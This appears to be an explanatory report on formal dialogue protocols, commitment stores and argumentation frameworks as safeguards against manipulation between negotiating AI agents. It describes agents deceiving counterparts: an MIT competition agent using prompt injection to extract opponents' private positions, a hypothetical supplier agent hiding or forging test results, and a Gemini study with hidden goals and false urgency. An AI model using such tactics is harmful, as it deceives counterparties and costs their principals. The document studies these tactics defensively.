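# Formal dialogue rules as a safeguard against manipulation between AI agents

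## Agents that argue and bargain, and what a dialogue rule is

Formal dialogue rules specify which kinds of utterance a speaker may make at each point in a conversation, what each utterance makes the speaker answerable for, and how the conversation ends. Philosophers wrote the first such rules to study human argument, and computer scientists later adapted them for software agents. Companies have now begun to let agents argue and bargain with one another, so the rules might also serve as a safeguard against manipulation.

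An agent is a program that sends messages and takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. In recent work, the agent is usually a language model with access to tools. Manipulation here means influencing another agent through lies, unfounded claims, withheld or slanted evidence, overload, or pressure that gives no reason. Agents with different principals often have an incentive to manipulate each other, because one side's gain can be the other's loss, while agents with the same principal have little incentive to do so.

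Such agents meet most obviously in buying and selling. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding supplier contracts at a volume no human team could handle, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The article also describes a competition, led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high-performing agent used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions. Prompt injection means slipping text into a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction.

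In a smaller trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each had a Claude model buy and sell personal belongings for them, with $100 to spend and no human sign-off. In the run that counted, the agents on both sides bargained in ordinary language, without a preset protocol, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model. When selling, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, against a median price of $12, yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even). Nobody had set the agents up to cheat, so this is evidence about skill, not manipulation. But the ratings suggest that principals may not notice afterwards when their agent came off badly.

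This report uses one invented example throughout. A supplier's agent tells a buyer's agent that a batch of pumps meets a five-year durability requirement. The supplier has three test reports on the batch, two showing a pass and one showing a failure, and the buyer's agent has seen none of them. Later sections change what the supplier's agent discloses, what it asserts and what the rules require of it.

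### What the message standards cover

The two agents need a way to reach each other, and two open standards now handle most of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Since August 2026 both have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

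MCP is more widely used than A2A. The project's announcement of its July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Figures for A2A are harder to interpret. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists more than 150 backing organisations and live use in supply chains and financial services, while Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. Both figures can be right, because an organisation can back a standard without using it.

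According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 of A2A, frozen in March 2026, standardises four things. An agent card is a file stating who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. A message consists of text, raw data, links or structured fields, and an artifact is what a task produces. In the pump case, the buyer's agent would fetch the supplier's card from a fixed web address, send a message asking about durability, and receive a reply. The reply might come with a task, which the buyer's agent would track until it reached a state such as "completed" or "failed".

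A2A has rules about message order, and software enforces them. A server that sends a status update before opening the task gets an error. But an A2A server delivers the sentence "this batch meets the five-year requirement" as text, in the same way whether it is true, false or a guess. The standard also treats the agent at the other end as opaque. Ghumare writes that the caller cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The buyer's agent therefore cannot see the supplier's test reports unless the supplier's agent sends them.

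Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, draw the general conclusion. A2A and MCP specify transport and discovery, and neither has anything in it to make the content of a negotiation fair or resistant to strategic manipulation. Security work on A2A has dealt with a different problem, impersonation, and version 1.0 answers it with signed agent cards. A signature can establish that the message about the pumps really came from the supplier. It is no help with the third report. (Albayaydh and Zhao go on to propose a layer that checks bargaining messages before delivery.)

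The gap also affects agents that cooperate. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, made several of their own specialist agents available through A2A. In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that the protocol did not carry enough provenance, meaning information about where an answer came from, for a second person to check it, so they wrote an extension to add it. Further rules can therefore be added on top of the message standards, but someone has to write them. Anyone who does so over MCP will also have to keep the conversation record elsewhere, because the July 2026 version dropped protocol-level sessions and each request is now independent. A2A does keep a history for each task.

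### Persuasion and negotiation

The right further rules depend on the kind of conversation the agents are having. The usual starting point is a 1995 classification by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, which sorts dialogues by their starting situation, their overall goal, and what each participant wants out of them. In *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney set out its six types roughly as follows.

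| Type | Starting situation | Overall goal | Each participant's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best for oneself |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Shared knowledge | Find a proof, or refute one |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Spread knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
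| Deliberation | A need to act | Reach a decision | Influence the decision |
| Eristic (quarrel) | Antagonism | Some accommodation in the relationship | Strike the other party, and win in onlookers' eyes |

Persuasion and negotiation matter most here and are easy to confuse. In a persuasion dialogue, the parties disagree about whether a proposition is true or an action is justified, and they try to settle the disagreement by giving reasons. They might argue about whether the pumps will last five years, for example. In a negotiation dialogue, they try to agree on how to divide something scarce, such as money or delivery slots. They might bargain over the price of the pumps, where no fact about the pumps makes one price correct. A persuasion dialogue that reaches a result has a winner and a loser, according to *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), while a successful negotiation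 produces an allocation that both sides accept.

Real conversations mix the types. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) describes a purchase that opens with a buyer's request for information, turns into persuasion when the seller argues for the importance of some feature, and ends in bargaining. If the buyer's agent wrongly accepts during the persuasion that the batch is durable, it can overpay even if it bargains flawlessly afterwards, because it overvalues the batch.

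Accounts differ on where asking ends and arguing begins. Atkinson and colleagues classify a two-party discussion by what each side believes at the start. If the supplier's agent believes the pumps are durable and the buyer's agent has no opinion, they class the exchange as information-seeking, in which one party asks and the other, who is supposed to know, answers. They class it as persuasion when the two beliefs conflict. Prakken, following Walton and Krabbe, also counts doubt as a point of view, so the buyer's agent enters a persuasion dialogue as soon as it doubts the claim. The difference affects what the buyer's agent can expect, because a claim under challenge needs reasons, while an answer from someone who knows may come without them.

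McBurney and Parsons object to the table's column of overall goals. They point out that only the participants in a dialogue have goals, and that these may have little to do with the dialogue's official purpose. A party can enter a negotiation to delay a deal, collect information about the other side, or send a signal to a third party, and it can conceal that purpose. Rules meant to guard against manipulation therefore shouldn't assume that every participant is trying to resolve the disagreement.

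### Hamblin and the parts of a dialogue system

Aristotle discussed rule-governed argument, and medieval logicians practised it as an exercise. Prakken dates the modern study to two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin, the first of them the 1970 book *Fallacies*. Hamblin gave each speaker a public store of statements, which researchers now call a commitment store. Whatever a speaker asserts goes into the store, and if the speaker must stay consistent, they may add only statements that fit with those already there. Hamblin called the store a kind of persona of beliefs and added that "it need not correspond with his real beliefs". Prakken gives the example of an accused person who defends their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty.

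For two decades the subject stayed mostly within philosophical logic and argumentation theory. From the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence, law, tutoring software and multi-agent systems took it up. Those working on agents had a practical motive, because the general-purpose agent languages of the time, KQML and FIPA ACL, allowed so many possible messages at each turn that the number of possible conversations exploded. In FIPA ACL, any agent could also speak at any time. Dialogue games were meant to reduce these choices while leaving agents enough freedom to argue, as McBurney and Parsons recount. Agents that exchange free text over A2A are again loosely constrained, and they have far more possible messages to choose from.

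A dialogue system is the full set of rules for one kind of dialogue. Prakken lists its parts, which the pump example can illustrate. The participants have roles, with the supplier's agent as proponent of the durability claim and the buyer's agent as its opponent. They use one language to make statements about the topic, here pumps and tests, and a second to claim those statements, ask why, take them back, and so on. Some systems also fix a background that nobody may dispute, such as the text of the five-year requirement. A logic determines what counts as an argument and which conclusions follow. Three kinds of rules govern the dialogue itself. The protocol determines which moves are legal at each point, including whose turn it is and when the dialogue stops. Effect rules update the commitment stores after each move, and outcome rules determine who has won or what the parties have agreed.

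Prakken, following Lauri Carlson, distinguishes logic, which defines the conditions under which a proposition is true, from a dialogue system, which defines the conditions under which an utterance is appropriate. A dialogue system in this sense does not include strategy, just as the rules of chess do not include advice on how to win, so two agents can follow the same rules with very different intentions.

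McBurney and Parsons give the example of a rule that bars an agent from asserting a proposition and later asserting its negation without first retracting the original assertion. Suppose the supplier's agent has claimed that the batch meets the five-year requirement. If it later claims, in a dispute over the warranty, that the batch never met that requirement, a program can reject the move by checking the record, without access to the test reports or the agent's internal state. But because the program checks only the record, it would accept a false original claim as long as the agent stuck to it.

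### Working out which arguments stand

After agents have exchanged arguments and counterarguments, many systems use an argumentation framework to determine which ones survive. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the idea in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument defeats which. It can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each defeat. Once the defeats are recorded, the content of the arguments doesn't affect the calculation.

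Suppose the failed test has come to light, and suppose further that somebody has found a fault in the equipment. The exchange then contains three arguments:

- A: Two test reports are passes, so the batch meets the requirement.
- B: A third report is a failure, so the two passes do not settle the matter.
- C: The rig in the third test was out of calibration, so its result does not count.

B defeats A, and C defeats B. Nothing defeats C.

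The grounded extension is the cautious choice of which arguments to accept. It contains the undefeated arguments and those they defend, directly or through a chain. A set S defends an argument A if every argument that defeats A is defeated by some member of S. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework, the grounded extension is the set reached by applying F to the empty set, then to each result until nothing changes.

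In the pump case F has to be applied three times, the last time only to confirm that nothing changes:

1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, and C is the only one.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. A's sole attacker is B, and C defeats B. B stays out, because nothing defeats C.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing has changed, so the procedure stops.

The grounded extension is {A, C}, so the durability claim stands. If the buyer's agent then produces a certificate showing that the rig was correctly calibrated, this new argument D defeats C, the extension becomes {B, D}, and A is no longer accepted.

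The effect of an objection also depends on its form. As worded above, B attacks the step from the passes to the conclusion. Prakken, using John Pollock's distinction, calls this undercutting. If B's conclusion were instead that the batch falls short, B would be a rebuttal, and A and B might defeat each other. If they did, and there were no other arguments, the grounded extension would be empty, so neither side would have established anything.

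The procedure is mechanical, and both agents can run it and get the same result. But it works only on the arguments it receives. If the supplier's agent does not disclose the failed test, the framework contains only A. Its grounded extension is then {A}, and the buyer's agent accepts the pumps on the basis of two of the three reports, even though the calculation contains no error. Can rules about what agents may say, what they must answer for and who has to prove what stop the supplier's agent from getting the pumps accepted in this way, or by some other kind of manipulation?

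## What counts as manipulation between agents

The supplier's agent could hide the failed test to get the pumps accepted. It could also forge a report, vouch for pumps it knows nothing about, send the buyer's agent more documents than it can review, or use scare tactics to rush its decision. A rule that stops one of these may not stop the others, so each needs its own definition.

### Four forms of dishonesty, defined by belief

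*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines four of the forms in a logic with three operators. Here s is the speaker and h is the hearer. Bₛσ means that the speaker believes the sentence σ, Iₛσ means that the speaker intends σ to be true, and Cσ means that the speaker communicates σ to the hearer. Operators can nest, so IₛBₕσ means that the speaker intends the hearer to believe σ. The signs ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then". Sincere communication is Cσ ∧ Bₛσ.

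| Form | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Cσ ∧ Bₛ¬σ ∧ IₛBₕσ | The speaker asserts σ, believes it is false, and intends the hearer to believe it |
| Bullshit | Cσ ∧ ¬Bₛσ ∧ ¬Bₛ¬σ | The speaker asserts σ while believing neither that it is true nor that it is false |
| Withholding | ¬Cσ ∧ Bₛσ ∧ Iₛ¬Bₕσ | The speaker believes σ, does not pass it on, and intends the hearer not to believe it |
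| Half-truth | Cσ ∧ Bₛσ ∧ IₛBₕσ ∧ Bₛ¬δ ∧ ¬C¬δ ∧ IₛBₕδ ∧ ¬BₛBₕδ ∧ BₛBₕ(σ → δ) | The speaker sincerely asserts σ so that the hearer will infer something else, δ, which the speaker believes is false and does not correct |

Suppose the supplier's agent alters the failed report to show a pass and sends it to the buyer's agent. It lies, because it asserts that the pumps passed, believes they did not, and intends the buyer's agent to believe they did. The condition does not require σ to be false. If the laboratory had misread a gauge and the pumps had in fact passed, the agent would still have lied. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (2009), had used a simpler condition, in which a liar utters p while knowing that p is false. Nobody can know that p is false unless it is false, so a liar in that sense always says something untrue. The version with beliefs suits agents better because they rarely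 have direct access to the facts.

Sakama and colleagues add a variant for speakers who can't expect to be believed. If the supplier's agent knows that the buyer's agent has already seen the genuine report, it can't intend the buyer's agent to believe in the pass, but it may want to look honestly mistaken. The variant replaces IₛBₕσ with IₛBₕBₛσ, the speaker's intention that the hearer believe the speaker believes σ.

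If an employee of the supplier forged the report and the agent passed it on in good faith, the dishonesty is the principal's. The agent was sincere, so it would not have breached a rule that covers only its own sincerity.

The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The supplier's agent bullshits if it guarantees five years of service without having opened any of the test reports. The basic condition doesn't mention intention, because some bullshitters don't care what the hearer ends up believing as long as they seem knowledgeable. A seller does care, and for that case Sakama and colleagues define intentional bullshit, which adds IₛBₕσ, the condition that the speaker intends the hearer to believe σ. They then prove that a speaker who communicates σ with this intention must be sincere, lying or intentionally bullshitting.

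A half-truth counts as sincere because the agent believes what it asserts. A rule that required agents to assert only what they believe would therefore forbid lies and bullshit but allow every half-truth.

Caminada links whether a speaker lies, misleads or bullshits to how the speaker is paid. A financial adviser on commission wants the client to believe something specific about a product, so has a reason to lie or, more likely, to mislead with selected facts. An adviser on an hourly fee only needs to seem expert, which is an incentive to bullshit. An agent whose developers score it on completed sales is in much the same position as the adviser on commission.

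### What silence does

The supplier's agent meets the condition for withholding when it leaves out the failed test, but also when it keeps quiet about the lowest price it would accept, which is ordinary bargaining. Sakama and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Carson, treat withholding as wrong when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to share the information, but their logic cannot express duties. Whether a silence is manipulative therefore depends partly on the rules in force. If a dialogue rule required agents to disclose all test results, leaving out the failed test would break that rule, even if the agents' beliefs stayed the same.

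If the supplier's agent also sends the two passes, it may be telling a half-truth, depending on which δ it wants the buyer's agent to infer. If δ is "the batch meets the requirement", two passes and a failure might leave the supplier's agent unsure whether δ is true, in which case Bₛ¬δ does not hold and the condition fails. If δ is "no test on this batch was a failure", the supplier's agent knows that δ is false, so the condition can hold even if the agent has no settled opinion about the pumps.

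Omissions are effective because agents usually have to draw conclusions that further information could overturn. In classical logic, as Caminada points out, a hearer who lacks a premise merely draws fewer conclusions, but a hearer reasoning with exceptions can draw wrong ones. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, will probably conclude that Tweety can fly. The buyer's agent can likewise reach a wrong conclusion when the test report is omitted.

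All four definitions concern the speaker's state of mind and what the speaker does or does not communicate. For Sakama and colleagues, deception also requires that the dishonest act bring about the belief the speaker wanted. If the buyer's agent disbelieves the forged report, the supplier's agent has lied without deceiving anyone.

They also rank half-truth as the least bad form, followed by withholding, bullshit and lying, and suggest that an agent that tells half-truths can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. This doesn't help the buyer much, because pumps that fail after two years are just as bad a purchase when everything the seller said was true.

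### Overload and pressure

The four definitions leave out two other ways of influencing an agent. One is overload, in which a speaker sends material that is too long or too complicated for the hearer to check with reasonable effort, and intends the hearer to go along without checking. For example, the supplier's agent might put the failed test on page 2,900 of a 4,000-page file, which would not count as withholding because the file does report the failure.

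Sakama and colleagues sort their four forms by which of the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims each one breaks. Lying breaks the maxim against saying what one believes false, and bullshit breaks the maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. Withholding and half-truth break the maxim to be as informative as the exchange requires. Overload could be classified the same way, since it breaks the maxims to say no more than the exchange requires and to be brief and orderly, which Sakama and colleagues don't match with any of the four forms.

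The logic cannot represent overload, because it assumes that a hearer recognises information as soon as a speaker sends it and that everyone believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is unrealistic.

The other missing form is pressure that gives no reason to believe the claim at issue. "Another buyer will take this batch at noon", if true, is a reason to decide quickly, but not a reason to believe that the pumps will last. If there is no other buyer, it is also a lie. Flattery can involve no falsehood at all. The supplier's agent might say, and even believe, that such an experienced buyer hardly needs the paperwork.

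Studies of AI systems that influence people count some appeals to emotion and some forms of pressure as manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, has a category for emotional influence, which covers excessive catering to the user and false pressure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements.

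In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the cues when its instructions told it to use them. When the instructions gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation, 8.8% did. Using more cues did not reliably lead to more belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on outsiders and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. An observer can therefore find the cues in a transcript without knowing whether they had any effect. The targets were all human, so the results don't establish how a buyer's agent would react.

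### Three philosophical accounts, applied to a program

Philosophers have looked for a feature that all manipulation shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most of their proposals into three groups.

Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. A pure example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without any thought. Few real tactics bypass deliberation so completely, though, and a looser definition that covers every non-rational influence would also count dressing well for a job interview as manipulation.

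According to trickery accounts of manipulation, the manipulator gets the target to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other faulty state, as Iago does with Othello. These accounts have difficulty explaining how nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative, since both can work on someone who hasn't been tricked.

The remaining group treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. For example, a doctor makes it clear that a refusal would be upsetting, and the patient takes the drug to keep the peace, without being convinced. But a manipulator can mislead someone without pressuring them, and most supporters of this account apply it only to some cases of manipulation.

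Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, whom the article also discusses, thinks that for many practical purposes explaining this matters less than identifying the particular feature of an influence that people object to. Her approach is sensible for dialogue rules, since they have to deal with particular kinds of move.

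All three accounts concern human targets. A language model may accept a claim in one conversation and reject it in the next, or change its answer when someone rewords the question, so it is unclear what its beliefs are or whether it has any.

Prompt injection is a fairly clear counterpart to bypassing, because the receiving model never weighs the inserted text as a claim. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists outsiders who manipulate agents in this way as a separate problem from agents that manipulate people. The omitted test report, however, did not bypass the reasoning of the buyer's agent. The omission succeeded because that agent correctly worked out which arguments stood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of the account by the philosopher Massimo Renzo that fits this case better, in which a manipulator exploits the target's ability to reason to make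 it respond badly to the reasons it has.

The faulty state that trickery requires doesn't have to be a belief. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* redefines dishonesty in terms of the arguments available to an agent. An agent lies when it declares an argument justified although its own argumentation framework implies that it is not, or the reverse. It bullshits when its claim rests on very few of the relevant arguments it could have had. It deceives when it selects which arguments to share in order to give one of the other party's arguments a status that the deceiving agent doesn't itself accept.

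On these definitions, bullshit comes in degrees. A supplier's agent that has read only the two passing test results has a weaker basis for claiming durability than one that has also read about the failed test and the faulty rig, even though both make the same claim. A program can meet all three definitions without having a mind, as long as it keeps a list of arguments. A language model on its own keeps no such list, so someone would have to add one.

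Pressure is the hardest of the three to carry over from people to AI agents. Nagging and disapproval are unpleasant for a person, while a program has nothing obvious to lose, although its principal might lose the batch. Flattery adds no argument to the framework, so a buyer's agent that decided purely by computing the grounded extension would be immune to it. But a language model takes the whole message as input, including the compliment, and any part of it can affect the answer. Whether flattery manipulates such an agent depends on its effect on the agent's output.

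### Incentives, intent and covertness

Some researchers instead define manipulation in terms of the system that exerts the influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence others if doing so increases its reward in training. Suppose the developers reward the supplier's agent for high sale prices. The agent then has an incentive to influence the buyer's agent, because its messages affect what the buyer's agent thinks of the pumps, and therefore the price and the reward. An agent that makes its sales by sending all three reports with an honest explanation has the same incentive, so the incentive is a reason to watch for manipulation but not evidence that any took place.

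Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" without implying consciousness. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One approach they discuss is to check whether a system adapts when the consequences of its actions change. A developer could run the supplier's agent once in a setting where disclosing the failure would lose the sale, and once where it wouldn't. If the agent hid the failure only when disclosure would lose the sale, it would be behaving as though it hid the failure to make the sale. The buyer's agent can't run this test because it has no copy of the supplier's agent.

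Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out would count a system as manipulative for something it did once by accident. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intent in the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or the foreseeable effects. For example, a supplier who rewards an agent only for sales could foresee that it might omit bad test results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk requires even less than intent. He considers someone a manipulator if they influence people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to those people, so a program with no wish to mislead could qualify.

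Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, since a target that knows about the influence is persuaded if it assents and coerced if it does not. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) reply in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is not hidden.

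Definitions also differ on what must be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from the user. This makes sense for people who chat with an assistant without knowing whose interests it serves. But a buyer's agent knows that the supplier wants to sell, so a strict reading would exclude even the forged report. Carroll and colleagues' definition includes the report, because the buyer's agent does not know how the supplier's agent is influencing it.

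Harm is hard to define when an AI system changes someone's political opinions, because people disagree about which changes are bad. It is easier to define in a purchase, where one can compare what the buyer paid with what it would have paid after seeing all three reports. But harm is still a poor test of manipulation, because the supplier's agent hid the failure whether or not the pumps last five years.

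### Which forms leave a trace

True statements can be the hardest to classify. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a person about real, recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. Similarly, the supplier's agent might truthfully remark that two of its last ten deliveries to the buyer's port arrived more than a month late.

The remark is a half-truth if a strike that has since ended caused both delays and the speaker expects the buyer's agent to conclude that this order is in danger too. If the danger is real, the remark is a useful warning. Either way, it has no bearing on durability, so if the buyer's agent responds by dropping its request for the test reports, the remark has also worked as pressure. The recorded words are the same in each case, so only the speaker's beliefs or the listener's reaction can distinguish them.

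The table shows the results of this test for all six forms, assuming that the agents keep a record of every message and cannot look into each other's files.

| Form | Pump example | In the public record | Where the manipulation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | A forged report | The false report, which looks like a genuine one | Only in private beliefs: the speaker believes the test was a failure |
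| Bullshit | A guarantee from an agent that has read no tests | The guarantee, and any failure to support it when challenged | Only in private beliefs: the speaker has no view either way, though a poor answer to a challenge is a clue |
| Withholding | Silence about the failed test | Nothing | Only in private beliefs: the speaker knows of the failure and wants it to stay unknown |
| Half-truth | Two passes, sent to suggest that there was no failure | A true statement | Only in private beliefs: the speaker believes the suggested conclusion is false |
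| Overload | The failure on page 2,900 of 4,000 | The amount and order of the material | Partly in the record; whether it was too much shows only in the effect on the listener |
| Pressure | A compliment, or a deadline | The wording | Partly in the record; whether it replaced a reason shows only in the effect on the listener, and whether the deadline is invented only in private beliefs |

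## Legal moves and public commitments

A program that supervises the two agents can read every message they send, but it cannot look into their files. Most dialogue rules therefore depend only on the moves so far. Prakken defines a protocol as a function that takes the dialogue up to now, a finite sequence of moves d = m₁, …, mₙ, and returns Pr(d), the set of moves that are legal next. A move m belongs to Pr(d) exactly when d followed by m is also a legal dialogue. The dialogue has ended when Pr(d) is empty. (The full definition has a second input, the background that nobody may dispute, which stays the same throughout.)

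A protocol has a public semantics if Pr(d), the set of legal moves after dialogue d, never depends on what the agents privately believe. Anyone with the transcript can then check whether a move was legal. Commitment stores are just as easy to check, because a speaker's new store depends only on the latest move and their previous store. Some protocols do refer to beliefs, and the next section covers them.

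### Six moves and their effects

Most systems for persuasion dialogue use some or all of the same six moves. In the table, φ and ψ are statements, ¬φ is the negation of φ, and S is a set of premises. The table shows typical replies, and individual systems differ in detail. *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken's later version of the same survey, adds the counterargument as a reply to "since".

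| Move | Meaning | Permitted replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | Asserts φ | why φ; claim ¬φ; concede φ | Adds φ |
| why φ | Asks for reasons for φ | φ since S; retract φ | No change |
| φ since S | Gives S as the reasons for φ | why ψ or concede ψ, for any premise ψ in S; a counterargument | Adds every premise in S; in some systems also φ, or "if S then φ" |
| concede φ | Admits φ | None | Adds φ |
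| retract φ | Declares no commitment, or no further commitment, to φ | None | Removes φ |
| question φ | Asks for the other party's opinion on φ | claim φ; claim ¬φ; retract φ | No change |

An assertion and a concession change the store in the same way, but a speaker normally has to defend only its assertions. Walton and Krabbe's system for "permissive persuasion dialogue" therefore keeps assertions and concessions in separate lists and allows challenges only to assertions. If the buyer's agent concedes that two tests were passes, nobody can ask it to prove that they were.

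### Paul and Olga

Prakken's standard example is an argument about whether a car is safe. It has eleven moves.

| | Move | Change in the stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul claims that his car is safe | Paul: + safe |
| 2 | Olga asks why it is safe | None |
| 3 | Paul argues that it is safe since it has an airbag | Paul: + airbag |
| 4 | Olga concedes that it has an airbag | Olga: + airbag |
| 5 | Olga claims that the car is not safe | Olga: + not safe |
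| 6 | Paul asks why it is not safe | None |
| 7 | Olga argues that it is not safe since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause | Olga: + newspaper reports |
| 8 | Paul concedes that the newspapers reported this | Paul: + newspaper reports |
| 9 | Paul argues that the reports prove nothing, since newspapers are unreliable on technology | Paul: + newspapers unreliable |
| 10 | Olga argues that the car is not safe since its maximum speed is very high | Olga: + high speed |
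| 11 | Paul retracts the claim that the car is safe | Paul: − safe |

At the end, the two stores contain at least the following:

- Paul: airbag, newspaper reports, newspapers unreliable.
- Olga: not safe, airbag, newspaper reports, high speed.

Both stores contain "newspaper reports" because Paul and Olga agree that the reports exist. They disagree about what the reports prove, and Olga never answers Paul's objection to them. She switches to the car's speed, and Paul gives up.

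In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, only the participants' points of view and commitments determine the outcome. The proponent wins when the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it. Under these rules, Olga wins at move 11. Nobody inspects the car, so the same eleven moves would be legal and would produce the same commitment stores even if it had no airbag.

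### Strict and loose protocols

Paul and Olga have a good deal of freedom. Olga makes two moves in one turn when she concedes that the car has an airbag and then claims that the car is not safe. She can also attack Paul's argument again after her first attack meets an objection. A stricter protocol may allow only one move per turn, only one reply to each move, or both.

A strict rule that allows only one reply to each move saves time, but Prakken (2001) points out in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* that a player in a position to win can then lose through one bad choice. The rule can also hurt a player who chose sensibly, because new information may turn up later. Suppose the supplier's agent argues that the batch is durable because it passed two tests on a certain rig. The buyer's agent replies that the batch failed a third test on the same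 rig. The supplier's agent answers that the rig was out of calibration. This undermines the two passes as well, but the buyer's agent has already used its one reply to the original argument and cannot object.

Protocols also differ on whether a reply can wait. Walton and Krabbe's rules require each turn to respond to everything in the other side's last turn except concessions and retractions. Other systems let a speaker postpone a reply, sometimes forever, since the point may stop mattering. Postponement is harmless between cooperative speakers, but the supplier's agent could use it to leave an awkward challenge unanswered while it talks about something else. Pure persuasion has a similar weakness, since Paul could have avoided losing by refusing to retract.

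Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, handles both problems by working out a provisional winner after every move. Each move after the first must name an earlier move by the other side and either attack it or surrender to it. "Why" and "since" moves are attacks, while "concede" and "retract" are surrenders. The status of a move then follows from the replies to it:

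- A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is *out*. A move with no replies is therefore *in*.
- Otherwise, the move is *out*.

The proponent is ahead whenever the opening claim is *in*. After move 10 of the car dialogue, Olga's argument about speed is *in* because it has no reply. That puts Paul's airbag argument *out*, which leaves Olga's original "why" *in*. Paul's opening claim is therefore *out*, so Olga is ahead even if Paul doesn't admit it.

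The framework can also require relevance. In the strict version, an attack is legal only if it changes the status of the opening claim, and a surrender is legal only where a corresponding attack would have changed it. The turn passes as soon as the speaker takes the lead. A looser version lets the speaker keep adding arguments after taking the lead, and the other side must answer all of them to regain it. This gives a manipulator some room to overload the other side, which a later section covers.

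Relevance in this sense concerns only the structure of the dialogue. Prakken notes that arguing that someone owes 50,000 dollars because the earth is round could pass the test. The supplier's agent could not answer a request for test reports with an unrelated remark about late deliveries, but it might be able to make the remark by presenting it as an argument about durability.

Systems also differ in when they enforce consistency. In one of Prakken's earlier systems, every move must leave the speaker's commitments consistent. In other systems, a contradiction can stand until the other side demands that the speaker resolve it by retracting something. Enforcing consistency at every move can silence a party that is right. Suppose the supplier's agent supports a premise by saying that the tests ran at full load and, when challenged, switches to a different reason without retracting the first.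 The buyer's agent then raises an objection based on the fact that the tests did not run at full load. The supplier's agent may have a good answer that grants this fact, but giving that answer would contradict its abandoned statement. The relevance rule also stops it from retracting the statement, because the retraction would not change who is ahead. Prakken uses an abstract case of this kind to show that adding the consistency rule can make a fair protocol unfair.

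### When silence counts as consent

In the rules above, a move changes only the speaker's own store. Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, built an influential system, called DC, on the principle that silence implies consent. Its purpose was to prevent circular argument. Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng (2000), in *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games*, spell out the effects of each DC move, and several of them fall on the hearer:

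- A statement enters both stores and stays in the hearer's until the hearer challenges or withdraws it.
- When a speaker gives φ as a reason for ψ, both φ and "if φ then ψ" enter both stores.
- When a speaker challenges φ, φ enters the store of the party under challenge, even if that party never said it.

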